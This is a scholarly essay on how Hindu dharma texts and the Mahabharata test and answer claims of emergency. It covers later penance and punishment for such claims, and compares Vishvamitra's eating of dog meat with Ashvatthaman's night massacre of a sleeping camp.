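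Baudhayana mentions an individual's circumstances only in connection with penance. He does not tell a hungry man to get a ruling before he eats, or treat eating without one as a separate offence. This is sensible, because ten scholars with the right specialities would take days to gather. But it means the assembly cannot stop a false claim in an urgent case. It can only make the claimant explain himself afterwards, and make the next person think about what he would have to explain.

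These rules for an assembly (parishad) include no case in which one heard a claim of distress and accepted or refused it, so they cannot show how often such claims came up or how strict the judges were. Olivelle (1999) warns in *Dharmasutras* that law books prescribe conduct and "do not tell us what people actually did". He still thinks they are useful to historians, partly because they record so much disagreement.

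Some experts held that taking a little fodder was not theft. Harita, whom Apastamba often cites, liked to object to other people's opinions with the words "That is false!" He said that a person must always get permission first, and that even coveting someone's property is theft. Disputes like this are good evidence that the learned argued about when need excuses taking, but not that they ever judged a starving man.

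### Custom as a check

Custom can guide a person without a meeting. He asks whether good people generally do what he has in mind in his situation. This kind of custom, sadachara, is difficult to fake in an emergency because one person cannot create a custom that quickly. The people who formed it also had no stake in his case.

Apastamba sets a high standard for the custom people should follow. In Olivelle's translation, a person should model his conduct on what Aryas, the people who follow Vedic culture, approve unanimously in all regions. These Aryas must be properly trained, elderly and self-possessed, and neither greedy nor deceitful (2.29.13-14). Apastamba remarks that right and wrong do not announce themselves and that the gods do not point them out, so people have to go by what Aryas praise and deplore (1.20.6-7).

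A rule requiring unanimity in every region would stop most dishonest claims, but it would also reject many honest ones, because most unusual disasters happen too rarely for good people everywhere to have agreed on what to do. Custom is probably most useful for ordinary misfortunes, such as a lost livelihood or a poor harvest, which many people have been through.

Apastamba draws on more people than the assembly does. He counts what women and Shudras know as part of dharma, and tells his readers to learn from them whatever his book leaves out (2.29.11-15). Olivelle thinks Apastamba uses the Veda mainly to rule customs out, so a region's customs bind its people unless they conflict with an explicit Vedic rule. Apastamba explains the Vedic authority of these customs by supposing that they rest on parts of the Veda that are now lost, which Olivelle calls a "theological fiction". The supposition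 makes a bad custom hard to attack, because a critic cannot consult the lost text.

Baudhayana says that people in the south eat stale food, eat with their wives and marry their cousins, while people in the north deal in wool, drink rum, live by the trade of arms and go to sea (1.2.1-4). He reports the view that each practice is acceptable where it is customary and a sin elsewhere. He adds that Gautama calls this view false, and the next rule dismisses both sets of practices because they go against the tradition of the shishtas (1.2.5-8). Baudhayana instead treats as authoritative the conduct of Aryavarta, the country of the Aryas, which he places south of the Himalaya (1.2.9). Some authorities confined Aryavarta to the land between the Yamuna and the Ganges.

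Under Gautama's rules, a Brahmin could become a soldier only after his own occupations had failed. But a nineteenth-century note in Hinduwebsite's copy reports that many Brahmin families in the north lived by enlisting in the British and Indian armies. A soldier from such a family would hardly need to claim distress, since his neighbours already accepted his work. Local custom can therefore make a claim of emergency unnecessary, though people in another district can use their own customs to recognise a false one.

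### The misdeeds of the ancients

Appealing to the conduct of good people is dangerous when those people are legendary, because the sages of the old stories steal, kill and break vows. Vishvamitra defended his meal by pointing to one of these sages. Apastamba rejects this kind of argument. He admits that people of ancient times broke the law and used violence, but says that their extraordinary power kept them from incurring sin. He adds that a man of later times who sees what they did and does the same "perishes" (2.13.7-9, in Olivelle's translation).

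Under this rule, a person could not justify eating dog just by citing Vishvamitra's example. They would have to show that they meet the conditions of a permission meant for ordinary people, such as Manu's for those in danger of death.

But Apastamba excuses the sages because of their power instead of saying that they were wrong, and someone with a high opinion of himself might think the excuse covers him too. Buhler's introduction to *Sacred Laws of Aryas* describes this power as "lustre", and also reports a passage in which some later people become similar to the ancient seers through merit left over from former lives. These people resemble the seers only in their knowledge of the Veda. A learned man would need to remember that Apastamba did not excuse the sages for their scholarship.

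Kumarila faced the same stories when he defended custom as a source of dharma. Nowakowska, in *Rāmavat Bhīṣma*, studies how epic narratives illustrated such discussions. Kumarila mainly answers that a good person's act is evidence of dharma only when he does it because he considers it dharma, so an act done out of anger or desire doesn't count. He also defends some individuals. Vyasa, for instance, had fathered sons with his half-brother's widows, and Kumarila argues that Vyasa's elders had told him to do so and that his austerities were powerful enough to bear it.

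This test improves on Apastamba's because it lets people admire a sage and still say that he did wrong. It also rules out much bad precedent, since few people who steal from greed believe that they are doing their duty. It would not rule out the act of Vishvamitra, who argued all night that eating the dog was compatible with dharma. His act would count as evidence if he was sincere, even if his reasoning was poor, and only he would know for certain whether he was.

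### Permissions that the learned withdrew

Later writers also withdrew some of the old permissions. In Hindu tradition the world passes through four ages, and the present one, the Kali age, is the last and worst. The practices forbidden in it are called kalivarjya. Hindupedia counts 55 of them and says the principle appeared mostly in the Puranas, a large body of religious texts, around 1000 CE. Other accounts date the first lists to about the twelfth century.

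Kane's chapter *Kalivarjya* describes the reasoning behind them. When two law texts conflicted, an interpreter could say that one of them applied to a bygone age. For example, Harita allowed women to undergo the initiation that begins Vedic study, and two later legal works decided that his words referred to another age. The interpreters could then forbid what Harita had allowed without saying he was mistaken.

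Some of the bans affect people in distress. One forbids niyoga, or levirate, in which another man fathers a child for a childless husband, as Satyavati proposed. Another forbids a Brahmin to eat food from people of lower varnas, which earlier texts had permitted. Hindupedia's short entry does not say whether this ban applies to a Brahmin who is about to starve. If it does, it cancels much of what Manu promised in his verse about the sky and the mud.

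A third ban abolishes the third stage of life, in which a man retires to the forest. Manu's assembly of ten was supposed to include men from the first three stages. Govinda had a more practical objection to including forest-dwellers, that living in the forest kept them from attending.

The bans show that the learned could reconsider a permission after people had lived with it for centuries, which neither a starving man nor a fixed rule can do. Public feeling sometimes influenced the learned. The notes to *History of Vegetarianism and Cow Veneration in India* quote a principle that a person should not do even a lawful act if it does not lead to heaven and people hate it. An old rule required a householder to provide a large ox or goat for a learned guest. One commentator in the notes says that the host should only tell the guest that the animal is for him, in the way people say "all this is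 yours", and should not give it away or kill it. He points out that there would not be an ox for every learned visitor. Another says that killing the animal was dharma in a different age.

The learned did not always agree about what to withdraw. Jolly (1924) reports in *Visvarupa* that the *Mitakshara*, an influential legal commentary, forbids levirate except when a bridegroom dies before the marriage is consummated. The commentator Vishvarupa permits it for Kshatriya women, as the epic does. Early writers had also disagreed about levirate. According to Olivelle, only Apastamba among them firmly opposed it, while Vasishtha let a woman whose husband had been missing for five years turn to one of his relatives or even to a stranger.

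A childless Kshatriya widow could therefore get a different answer depending on whom she asked. If she knew this, she could choose her expert, and the check would be weaker than it looked. If everyone followed the *Mitakshara*, she could not do this, but almost no widow would get the exception, however desperate her family was. A ban for a whole age has the same disadvantage as Manu's phrase "even in a time of distress".

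### Yudhishthira's objection

In chapter 252 of Book 12, Yudhishthira makes a deeper objection to this view. Bhishma has taught him that the acts of the good constitute dharma, but people identify the good by their acts, so the definition is circular. He calls it "a begging of the question" in the translation at Mahabharata Online. He says that watching people doesn't help much, because some ordinary people do wrong while appearing to do right, and some extraordinary people do right through acts that look wrong.

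He also applies the problem to distress. A person in distress has different duties from a person who is well off, and he asks how anyone could learn the duties of distress from the scriptures alone. His question in the Sanskrit verse, as given in Vedapath's *Daṇḍa, Ahiṃsā, and Proportional Kingship*, is literally how emergencies can be known by recitation. "Emergencies" may be shorthand for the duties that go with them, as the translators assume. But if Yudhishthira means the word literally, he doubts that a man who has memorised every rule for distress could recognise distress.

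By the end of his speech, he seems to have given up on finding a foundation. He concludes that whatever the learned of ancient times called dharma is still dharma today, and that this is how the distinctions that govern the world became permanent. His conclusion describes how custom gets its authority but gives no reason to think the ancients were right.

Bhishma comes closest to a reply in Book 13 (section 162 in Mahabharata Online), when Yudhishthira asks him to rank perception, inference, scripture and the practices of the good. Bhishma tells him to take his doubts to good people who are always contented and whose understanding the scriptures have formed. When Yudhishthira is still confused, Bhishma tells him to stop arguing and "follow me like a blind man". This hardly answers the question, because a blind man still has to choose his guide, and Yudhishthira was asking how to choose. It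 also fits badly with chapter 140, where Bhishma told him that duty must spring from the understanding.

Bhishma gives a better answer later in the same chapter, when Yudhishthira asks how to recognise the good and he lists their everyday habits. Good people do not relieve themselves on a public road, in a cow-pen or in a rice field. They don't talk while they eat. They make way for the old and for people carrying loads, and they look after their guests and servants. Anyone can observe these things, and hardly anyone would argue about them. The same is true of Baudhayana's store of grain.

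Such signs let people escape the circle, because they can identify a good judge without first settling the disputed case. They can see how he behaves in cases where everyone agrees, and then ask him whether a starving man may steal. They do need to agree on the easy cases, such as how to behave in a cow-pen, but they probably can even if they disagree about eating dog meat.

The answer assumes that someone who behaves well in ordinary life will also judge well about emergencies. Yudhishthira's statement that the two situations have different duties is a reason to doubt this. A man who has never gone hungry may be honest, learned and courteous, and still not know how long a hungry person can wait. His past rulings on claims of distress would be better evidence of his judgment, but neither Manu nor Baudhayana includes them among the qualifications for an assembly.

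## Penance, return and punishment after the act

Some of the law books let a starving man act on his own judgment, since he cannot wait for an assembly, but require him to account for it later. When the distress ends, he must stop, purify himself, give up what he wrongly gained and return to his own duty. If he never needed the exception, or refuses to stop using it, he can expect punishment in this life or the next.

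### Stopping when the distress ends

A person must return to his proper livelihood once the distress ends, a rule Bowles finds in Apastamba (1.21.4) and in the law book attributed to Yajnavalkya (3.35), which is later than Manu's. Apastamba puts it at the end of his rules on trade, so a Brahmin who reads what he may sell also reads that he must later stop. Similarly, in Buhler's translation, *Laws of Manu*, a Vaishya who has been living as a Shudra should give up the lower work when he is able to (10.98).

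In Jolly's translation in *The Minor Law Books*, Narada adds that a Brahmin who has lived through the distress on what he earned by a Kshatriya's work must perform a penance and give up that work. Jolly's note refers to Yajnavalkya's verse.

Other people can check the end of an emergency more easily than its beginning. A man's neighbours may not know how close he was to ruin when he became a soldier, but they know when the rains came back. The end of a private misfortune is harder to check, and "when he is able" is vague enough to let him delay his return. He may have debts, or doubts about next year's harvest. He may also have no pupils because he has spent three years in the army. The exception is then prolonging the distress, and he could honestly claim it for the rest of his life.

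### What the penance involved

Prayashchitta, the Sanskrit word for penance, means an act that removes the fault of an earlier one. Manu spends most of his eleventh chapter on it. Twice-born men who want to atone for following forbidden occupations must perform three krichchhras, or "hard" penances (11.193 in *Laws of Manu*). Each lasts twelve days: the man eats only in the morning for three days, only in the evening for three, and only food given to him unasked for three, and then fasts for three (11.212). A Brahmin who had lived as a soldier would therefore follow this regimen for 36 days.

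Other breaches have their own penances:

- Trading, serving Shudras or accepting presents from people of bad repute makes a man unworthy to receive gifts. He performs a lunar penance for a month, eating one mouthful less each day as the moon wanes and one more each day as it waxes (11.70, 11.126, 11.217).
- Selling forbidden goods is a minor offence that causes loss of caste. The seller may perform either a lunar penance or the penance for killing a cow, which means three months of living with cattle and a gift of ten cows and a bull to learned Brahmins (11.63, 11.109-118).
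- Someone who eats a carnivorous animal, which presumably includes a dog, lives on hot water, hot milk, hot butter and hot air for three days each (11.157, 11.215). This is far lighter than the long austerities Vishvamitra performed after his meal.

Manu does not make clear whether a man owes these penances if his distress was real. He says that Brahmins in distress commit no sin when they teach, sacrifice for or accept gifts from despicable people (10.103). Eight verses later he says that a man removes the guilt of accepting such gifts by throwing them away and performing austerities (10.111). The later verse may apply only to people who were not in distress, or Manu may think that a bad gift leaves a stain even on someone who was right to take it. Narada is clearer, since he orders the penance for a Brahmin who really has lived through a time of distress.

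Penance carries less shame when people who claimed an emergency honestly perform it too. If only false claims called for penance, anyone who performed it would be admitting that he had lied, and few people would volunteer. Manu also tells people not to reproach anyone who has atoned (11.190). Still, it seems unfair to make someone atone for something he was allowed to do.

Some of his other remarks fit a justified act badly. He says that a sinner becomes pure only by resolving not to repeat the deed, and that he must not commit it a second time (11.231-233). This is reasonable advice for a thief, but if a man was right to eat forbidden food in one famine, he would be right to eat it in the next, so he can sincerely promise only that he won't eat it in a good year.

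A month of fasting would also be especially hard on a man who has just survived a famine. Manu tells whoever sets a penance to consider the offender's strength, but only for offences that have no fixed penance (11.210).

### Giving up the gains and being readmitted

Brahmins who have acquired property by a reprehensible act become pure by giving it up, reciting prayers and performing austerities (11.194). Giving up the property is probably the most effective part of the method, because a Brahmin might accept five weeks of hunger in exchange for several years of a soldier's pay, but not if he also had to give up the pay.

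A man whose need was real also loses little under the rule. If he spent his wages on food for his family, he has nothing left to surrender. If he comes home with a chest of silver, which suggests that he kept earning after the need had passed, he has to give up the silver.

Manu tells a man who has accepted a bad gift to throw it away, which returns nothing to the giver. But he requires a thief who has stolen something of small value to return it before doing his penance (11.165). For stolen food, the next verse prescribes only that the thief swallow five products of the cow, and does not mention repayment.

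The community then decides whether to take the offender back. A man who has accepted presents from a wicked person spends a month in a cow-house, living on milk and reciting a Vedic prayer three thousand times. When he comes out, emaciated, the Brahmins ask whether he wants to become their equal again. He promises not to offend again and scatters some grass, and if the cows eat it, the Brahmins readmit him (11.195-197). The cows would eat grass from almost anyone, so his thinness is better evidence that he did the penance. It is hard to fake a month of fasting in front of people who saw him go in.

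The ceremony for an outcaste is harsher. A Brahmin who sells meat immediately becomes an outcaste. His relatives offer a libation of water as they would for a dead man, and a slave woman kicks over a full pot. After that nobody may talk to him, sit with him or give him a share of an inheritance. After his penance, his relatives bathe with him in a holy pool, and he goes home and resumes his family duties (11.183-188). The prospect of return gives him a reason to admit what he did, which permanent exile would not.

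### Ways around the penance

Manu prescribes separate penances for sins that nobody knows about, and they can be much easier. A man who has secretly accepted a forbidden gift or eaten forbidden food becomes pure after reciting certain Vedic verses for three days (11.254). If people know that he accepted a gift from a wicked man, he must spend the month in the cow-house. Only a man who knows the verses can perform the easier penance, so a learned man has a good reason to keep quiet. This works against the duty to confess a taking when the owner asks.

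Distress can also excuse a person from the penance. Bowles reads one of Manu's verses (11.227 in his numbering, 11.228 in Buhler's) to mean that a wrongdoer in a time of distress can free himself from evil through generosity. In Buhler's translation, he may do this when no other course is possible. Someone then has to decide whether the wrongdoer is unable to fast. A destitute man has nothing to give, so people with money are best placed to use this exception.

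If a man's mind is still uneasy after his austerities, Manu tells him to repeat them until it is satisfied (11.234). The offender therefore judges for himself when he has done enough. A scrupulous man might keep fasting long after he had atoned, and one who had talked himself into the original exception would probably feel satisfied early.

### Punishments that people can impose

Narada gives the Brahmin who stays a soldier because he enjoys it the shaming name "arrow back". In Jolly's translation, society must also expel him for leaving the path of duty (1.60, which is 1.56 in the edition Bowles uses). A commentator explains that others must not admit him to funeral meals and other religious ceremonies. This was a serious penalty because a Brahmin depended on such occasions for his standing and some of his income, though it would matter less to a man who had come to prefer the company of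 soldiers.

Narada tells the king to inflict a severe chastisement on a Brahmin who sells prohibited goods (1.67 in Jolly's numbering). In the verse before, he lets a Brahmin exchange sesame for an equal quantity of grain if it is for a medicine or an offering, or "if necessity can be shown". Together, the two rules suggest that a seller who came before the king would have to prove his need. Narada does not say what proof would be enough.

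If people greedily take up a higher class's work, Manu has the king confiscate their property and banish them (10.96). Medhatithi, in Jha's translation of his commentary, takes the verse to bar all other classes from the Brahmin's occupations, such as teaching.

Manu 10.96 is a weak check on false claims of distress. In the verse before, Manu forbids a Kshatriya to adopt his betters' way of life even in distress, so a true claim would not have excused him either. Nor does 10.96 apply to a Brahmin who trades out of greed rather than need, because he has taken a lower occupation, not a higher one. The rule protects the Brahmins' monopoly much better than it deters false claims. It also requires the king to establish a man's greed, which is harder to see than his occupation.

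### Punishments left to karma

Manu leaves part of the punishment to karma, the process by which a person's acts shape his later lives. A twice-born man who follows the rules for distress when he is not in distress gets no reward for it in the next world (11.28). Manu says that gods and sages made a substitute for the main rule because they feared dying in times of distress, and he calls a man evil-minded if he uses the substitute when he could follow the main rule (11.29-30). The Mahabharata repeats verses 11.29-30 (12.159.15-16).

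In Jha's translation, Medhatithi applies the first verse only to a man who can afford the animal and soma sacrifices but performs a cheaper offering that Manu allows when those are impossible. Later writers treated the principle as general. One legal digest in Jha's notes explains that nobody is entitled to the secondary course as long as he can follow the primary one.

Loss of reward suits Medhatithi's case very well, because the rich man who makes the cheap offering wants heaven and loses it through his dishonesty. The penalty is much less effective against a Brahmin who becomes a soldier for the pay, because he has already received what he wanted.

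Manu has a stronger threat for people who leave their own duty without need, which is a bad rebirth (12.70). Bowles distinguishes this from the ordinary rule about returning to one's own duty after distress, because here Manu assumes that the person took up the lower livelihood as an indulgence. Manu also says that people who do not expiate their crimes are reborn with afflictions. A thief of grain is reborn with defective limbs, and a thief of cooked food with indigestion (11.50-54). These verses may have frightened some thieves, but they also gave people a reason to see a disabled neighbour as a criminal.

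### Liars and people who deceive themselves

A man who falsely claims distress knows he is lying, so the king's punishments will deter him if he thinks someone can expose him. Much can depend on whether the claim is true. A Brahmin who deliberately steals grain or cooked food from another Brahmin's house owes a year of krichchhras (11.163), whereas a man who has really missed six meals may take food from a suitable owner without punishment. But if only the liar knows how much he has eaten, he has little to fear from the king. Karma does not depend on witnesses, so it could still deter him if he believes in it, though a man prepared to lie about dharma for money may not think much about his next life.

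Someone who has deceived himself into thinking he is in distress is harder to deter with threats, because he assumes the penalties for false claims are meant for other people. He can also sincerely deny being greedy. If he is devout, the warning about rebirth might still make him reconsider, because he could worry that karma depends on his actual need and not his opinion of it. But he would have this worry only if he already doubted himself a little.

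Penance and the loss of gains are more likely than the king's punishments to affect a man who deceives himself about an emergency, because he expects to bear them even if his claim is true. A Brahmin who knows that he will have to fast for five weeks and give up his profits has a reason to ask whether he could manage without opening a stall, even if he doesn't doubt his own honesty. A liar may skip the penance or do the three-day version in secret. Penance is therefore a better check on self-deception than on fraud, for which the king's punishments work better.

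### What a later reckoning cannot repair

The main advantage of judging afterwards is that nobody starves while waiting for permission. The judges also have more evidence, because by then they know how much the man brought home and whether he stopped when the harvest came in.

Penance works best when the person who breaks the rule bears most of the harm. A man who eats impure food takes on the fault himself and can fast for it. If he takes another hungry man's last meal, his fasting won't feed that man. Had Ajigarta killed his son, no penance in Manu would have helped the boy. Manu partly recognises this when he tells people not to live with those who have killed children, women or people who came to them for protection, even after the killers have purified themselves (11.191). This rule makes the killers' neighbours safer, but it doesn't help the victims.

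Penance also depends on the offender being there afterwards and caring what happens to him. He has to want his place at the funeral meals, or fear the king, or fear his next birth. If he dies before he has atoned, the doctrine of rebirth holds that his fault follows him into another life. But a Brahmin who enlists far from home, among people who do not know his class, can keep his pay and avoid being expelled. If he isn't afraid of rebirth either, he has no reason to come back and do the penance.

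## A claim of necessity the epic condemns: Ashvatthaman's night attack

Penance and the threat of a bad rebirth have little effect on a man who no longer cares what happens to him. Ashvatthaman has reached that state in Book 10 of the Mahabharata, the Sauptikaparvan. He is a Brahmin who has lived as a warrior, and on the night after his side loses the great war, he decides to kill the victors in their sleep. His uncle Kripa wants others to judge the plan, and for most of the first five chapters the two men argue about whose judgment Ashvatthaman should follow. Chapter numbers in Book 10 are the same in the critical edition and the older numbering, according to the concordance in *The Mahabharata* (2019).

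### The owl and the ancient verses

Ashvatthaman, Kripa and an allied chief called Kritavarman are the only fighters left on the losing side. Their leader Duryodhana, a cousin and rival of the Pandavas, lies on the battlefield with broken thighs. In Ganguli's *Mahabharata Sauptika Parva*, the three men, wounded and afraid of pursuit, hide in a forest and lie down under a banyan tree. The other two fall asleep, but Ashvatthaman is too angry to sleep. He watches an owl approach quietly and kill many sleeping crows. In Kate Crosby's translation for the Clay Sanskrit Library, he realises that the bird "has given me a lesson in the art of war".

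Ashvatthaman has vowed in front of Duryodhana to kill the Pandavas, but a fair fight would only get him killed, while trickery might work. He tells himself that people who know the scriptures prefer a certain means to an uncertain one, that a man who lives as a Kshatriya must put up with the blame, and that the Pandavas have used deceit at every step. He also remembers some ancient verses about striking an enemy's troops when they are tired, wounded, eating, retreating, resting in camp or asleep in the dead of night.

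If Ashvatthaman has to kill the Pandavas and cannot do it by day, he has to do it by night. But he has to kill them only because he swore to, and nobody will starve if he breaks the vow. Medhatithi's sacrificer could create a need in much the same way, by planning a rite he could not afford.

Ashvatthaman wakes the others and tells them his plan. They are ashamed and give him no proper answer. He weeps over Duryodhana and asks them to say what the three of them should do, if grief has not driven away their wisdom. By then he has already pledged himself to the attack several times, so he is asking for advice after making his decision.

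### Kripa's first reply

In SriPedia's *Mahabharata, Book 10*, which reproduces Ganguli's translation, Kripa begins by saying that success needs both destiny and effort, just as rain produces a crop on a ploughed field but nothing on a mountain. Since a person controls only the effort, he should ask his elders what is good for him and then do it. A man who consults nobody and acts from passion, anger, fear or greed soon loses what he has. Duryodhana ignored his well-wishers and took advice only from wicked people, and his followers now share his ruin.

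Kripa then says that the calamity has "scorched my understanding" and that he cannot see what would be good for them. He adds that a man in this condition should rely on the understanding of his friends. He proposes that they go to Dhritarashtra, the blind king who is Duryodhana's father, to Queen Gandhari, and to Vidura, the king's half-brother and counsellor. They should ask these three what to do and follow their advice.

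Kripa taught weapons to both sides of the family and could have given a ruling himself, but he disqualifies himself because he has been through the same defeat as his nephew. In the dog-meat story, Bhishma lets a learned and disciplined man rely on his own intelligence in a calamity. Kripa thinks a calamity can disable such a man's intelligence, and that his training then does not qualify him to judge until he has recovered.

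His choice of judges is open to criticism because Dhritarashtra and Gandhari have just lost a hundred sons to the Pandavas and might have wanted revenge as badly as Ashvatthaman did. Vidura is a better choice because he has already contradicted his own side and might do so again. When Dhritarashtra hears of the defeat, he laments that Duryodhana did not listen to Vidura, whose words have now come true.

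### Ashvatthaman's refusal

Ashvatthaman answers that understanding differs from man to man and that everyone is pleased with his own (10.3.3). Wisdom Library's Sanskrit text supports Ganguli's wording. Translated closely, the second half of the verse says that all people are satisfied, each separately, with their own wisdom. The verb, tushyanti, has the same root as atmatushti, the self-satisfaction that Manu lists last among the sources of dharma. Ashvatthaman attributes this satisfaction to everyone, wise or foolish, so on his account it is no evidence that a man is right.

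In Ganguli's translation, Ashvatthaman goes on to say that a man thinks differently in youth, middle age and old age, and that terrible distress or great prosperity disturbs his understanding. He concludes that each man should settle on the best plan he can and carry it out. He says that a good physician likewise uses his own intelligence to diagnose a disease and prescribe for it, and that other people disapprove of what he does.

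Kripa could have used most of these premises against Ashvatthaman. If distress disturbs the understanding, a man who has just lost his father, his king and his army has a strong reason to ask someone else. Ashvatthaman shows at most that nobody's judgment is reliable, which gives him no reason to prefer his own. The comparison with a physician also weakens his case, because a physician usually treats someone else. Ashvatthaman is prescribing for himself, and he says the remedy is meant to dispel his own grief.

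Ashvatthaman pleads misfortune only after this. He says that the Creator gave each class its own excellence, and that a Brahmin without self-restraint deserves blame. He was born a Brahmin, but he argues that bad luck has "wedded" him to a Kshatriya's practices and that it would be ignoble to take up a Brahmin's duties now. He says he could not speak among men unless he avenged his father, Drona, and his king.

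The law of distress lets a Brahmin live by fighting but expects him to stop when the distress ends, whereas Ashvatthaman uses his bad luck as a reason not to stop. That bad luck may also have been partly his family's choice. In *Kṛpa*, Köhler (2024) says that Drona and Kripa, both Brahmins, fought for Duryodhana for wealth and against their better judgment. Shortly before Drona died, the Pandava brother Bhima accused him of abandoning his own work and killing many men for the sake of one son, Ashvatthaman, and asked whether he was not ashamed (7.165.31).

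### Kripa's second and third attempts

Kripa next offers Ashvatthaman another way to fight (10.4). He tells Ashvatthaman, who has not slept for many nights, to take off his armour and rest. In the morning Kripa and Kritavarman will join him in a daylight attack, and the three of them will either win or die and go to heaven. Ashvatthaman replies that grief, anger, schemes for gain and desire each keep a man awake, and that he is suffering from all four. He says he cannot control his anger, an admission that would require a judge to leave the case.

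In chapter 5, in Ganguli's translation, Kripa finally says that the act is wrong. He begins by saying that a fool can attend on a learned man all his life and understand nothing of dharma, as a wooden ladle never tastes the soup, while a wise man learns from him in a moment, as the tongue does. Friends should try to hold a man back from sin, he says, and a man who lets them will prosper. He tells Ashvatthaman that dharma does not approve of killing people who are asleep, have laid down their arms, have surrendered, or have lost their chariots or horses, and that anyone who attacks the sleeping camp will sink into a bottomless hell. He adds that Ashvatthaman has never committed even a small offence, and that this one would look like a red spot on a white sheet.

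Ashvatthaman agrees with all of it. He then says that the Pandavas have already broken the bridge of righteousness into a hundred pieces, and lists five attacks:

- Dhrishtadyumna, a prince of the Panchalas, who are the Pandavas' main allies, killed Drona after Drona had put down his weapons.
- Arjuna, the third Pandava brother, killed Karna while Karna's chariot wheel was stuck in the ground.
- Arjuna brought down Bhishma, who had laid his weapons aside, by placing the warrior Shikhandi in front of him.
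- Satyaki, another ally, killed Bhurishravas, who had sat down on the battlefield to fast to death.
- Bhima struck Duryodhana down unfairly in a duel with maces.

Ashvatthaman asks why Kripa does not censure these men, and Kripa does not answer. The question is fair but does not help his case much. The list might justify catching Dhrishtadyumna unarmed, since that is how Dhrishtadyumna caught Drona, but it gives no reason to kill the thousands of others asleep in the camp.

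Ashvatthaman also stops claiming that the attack is permissible. He says that he will kill a sinful man by a sinful act, and that he does not care if he is reborn as a worm or a winged insect. Vishvamitra also wavers about whether eating the dog is a sin, but he promises to do penance, which Ashvatthaman does not. The threat of such a rebirth cannot deter Ashvatthaman because he has already accepted it.

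He yokes his horses and leaves. Kripa and Kritavarman, having failed to stop him, go with him.

### The massacre and the curse

At the gate of the camp a terrifying being stands guard, and Ashvatthaman uses up all his weapons on it without effect (10.6). He remembers Kripa's words and calls himself a fool for ignoring them. He recites the rule he is breaking, which forbids attacks on sleeping people, among others. But instead of turning back, he offers his own body in sacrifice to the god Shiva (10.7), who, according to the summary of Crosby's translation, takes hold of him. He sees that he is wrong when his weapons fail and forgets it when a god helps him, which suggests he is judging the act by whether it succeeds.

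In SriPedia's text, Kripa and Kritavarman wait at the gate, and Ashvatthaman tells them he is sure they will let no man escape alive. In Ganguli's version, Dhrishtadyumna's driver tells Yudhishthira the next morning that the attackers have killed Draupadi's sons, all the children of her father Drupada, and thousands of men, elephants and horses.

Ashvatthaman brings the news to Duryodhana, who is still lying on the ground, and presents it as pleasant to hear. In the bilingual text at Ambuda, he counts seven survivors on the Pandava side and three on his own. The seven include all five Pandava brothers, whom he had sworn to kill but who had spent the night elsewhere. The raid gains his side nothing, because Duryodhana is dying and three men cannot hold a kingdom, and Yudhishthira still takes the throne.

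When the Pandavas catch up with him, Ashvatthaman launches a weapon that could destroy the world, then turns it on the wombs of the Pandava women. In Krishnakosh's *Mahabharata Sauptika Parva Chapter 16*, Krishna responds by calling him a coward and a killer of children, and curses him to wander the earth for 3,000 years, alone, with nobody to talk to. He will stink of pus and blood, carry every disease and have no place among men. Krishna says the unborn heir, Parikshit, will die but come back to life and live long.

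The isolation resembles Manu's rule against living with people who have killed children. It also suits a man who would not listen to advice. But Krishna pronounces it after the attack on the wombs, so it is not simply a verdict on the night raid. Sanjaya, the narrator, gives better evidence about the raid. He belongs to the losing court and is speaking to Duryodhana's father, yet he calls the plan wicked as soon as Ashvatthaman forms it.

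### Ashvatthaman and Vishvamitra compared

Both men were learned Brahmins, both cited precedents, and both waited until their victims were asleep. Bhishma nevertheless holds up Vishvamitra as an example to follow. The two cases differ on five points:

| | Vishvamitra | Ashvatthaman |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Had begged through the hamlet and got nothing | Rejected an open battle the next morning |
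| Advisers | The learned had scattered in the famine | Kripa was beside him, and he could have reached the elders |
| Harm | The owner lost some meat in a famine | Thousands of sleeping people lost their lives |
| Motive | To stay alive | To avenge his father and relieve his grief |
| Repair | He could do penance and might have replaced the food | Nobody could bring back the dead of the camp |

The difference in harm best explains why the epic accepts Vishvamitra's claim of necessity and condemns Ashvatthaman's. Vishvamitra excused forbidden food only where it involved no killing, and his act met that condition. If he had killed the Chandala for the haunch, he would still have been starving and without advisers, but Bhishma could hardly have used him as a model. If Ashvatthaman had crept into the camp to steal food, it is hard to imagine Krishna cursing him for it. The chance of repair also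 separates the two cases, mostly because penance repairs killing less well than any other harm. Krishna does undo one death, Parikshit's, but he does so by reviving him, not through penance.

Motive also matters, because it determines what counts as an alternative. Checking whether a man has tried the alternatives therefore means little without first asking what he is trying to achieve. Ashvatthaman was probably right that he could not kill the Pandavas in a fair fight, so the night attack was about as necessary to his goal as the dog meat was to Vishvamitra's survival. But under the law of distress, staying alive is a reason to break a rule, and Ashvatthaman did not need to kill anyone to stay alive. He could have gone to sleep, as Kripa suggested, or left.

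Ashvatthaman's refusal to consult advisers explains less of the epic's condemnation than it seems to. He could certainly have consulted them. In the text at Mahabharata Online, the three fighters meet Dhritarashtra after the massacre, when he has travelled no more than two miles, and Kripa speaks to Gandhari. By waiting, Ashvatthaman would have lost the chance of surprise, but no life depended on that. His refusal made a terrible mistake more likely. But if Dhritarashtra and Gandhari, grieving for their sons, had approved the raid, it would still have been a massacre of sleeping people. And Vishvamitra did not follow the only advice he received.

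Learning, precedent and divine favour do not distinguish Ashvatthaman from Vishvamitra. Ashvatthaman's precedent is the closer fit, because the verses he cites mention sleeping troops, whereas Agastya, whose meal Vishvamitra cites, was not starving. Indra sent rain after Vishvamitra took the meat, but Shiva also helped Ashvatthaman, and Krishna later tells Yudhishthira that Ashvatthaman succeeded only through Shiva's favour (10.18). A reader who treats the rain as approval of the theft would have to explain why Shiva's help does not count as approval of the massacre.

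### The victors' own breaches

The condemnation looks less secure because the victors also pleaded necessity. Krishna knows that the Pandavas cannot defeat Drona while he is armed. He suggests that they deceive him, so Bhima kills an elephant named Ashvatthaman and tells Drona that Ashvatthaman is dead, and Drona lays down his weapons in grief. After Duryodhana's fall, Krishna tells the Pandavas that they could never have beaten such opponents without deceit (9.60). Ashvatthaman reasons in nearly the same way under the banyan tree, yet Krishna, who accepted that reasoning from his own side, later curses him.

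Bailey's *Where Have All the Battle Rules Gone?* examines the death of Bhurishravas and finds conflicting interpretations of dharma within the epic. Bhurishravas was about to kill Satyaki in a duel when Arjuna intervened and cut off his arm. Bhurishravas and many of the witnesses thought this violated a Kshatriya's ethics, while Arjuna defended it as protecting an ally. Experienced warriors who had seen the same event could not agree on whether the need to save a friend excused it. The publisher's summary of Crosby's translation is blunter: "Both sides succumbed to treachery."

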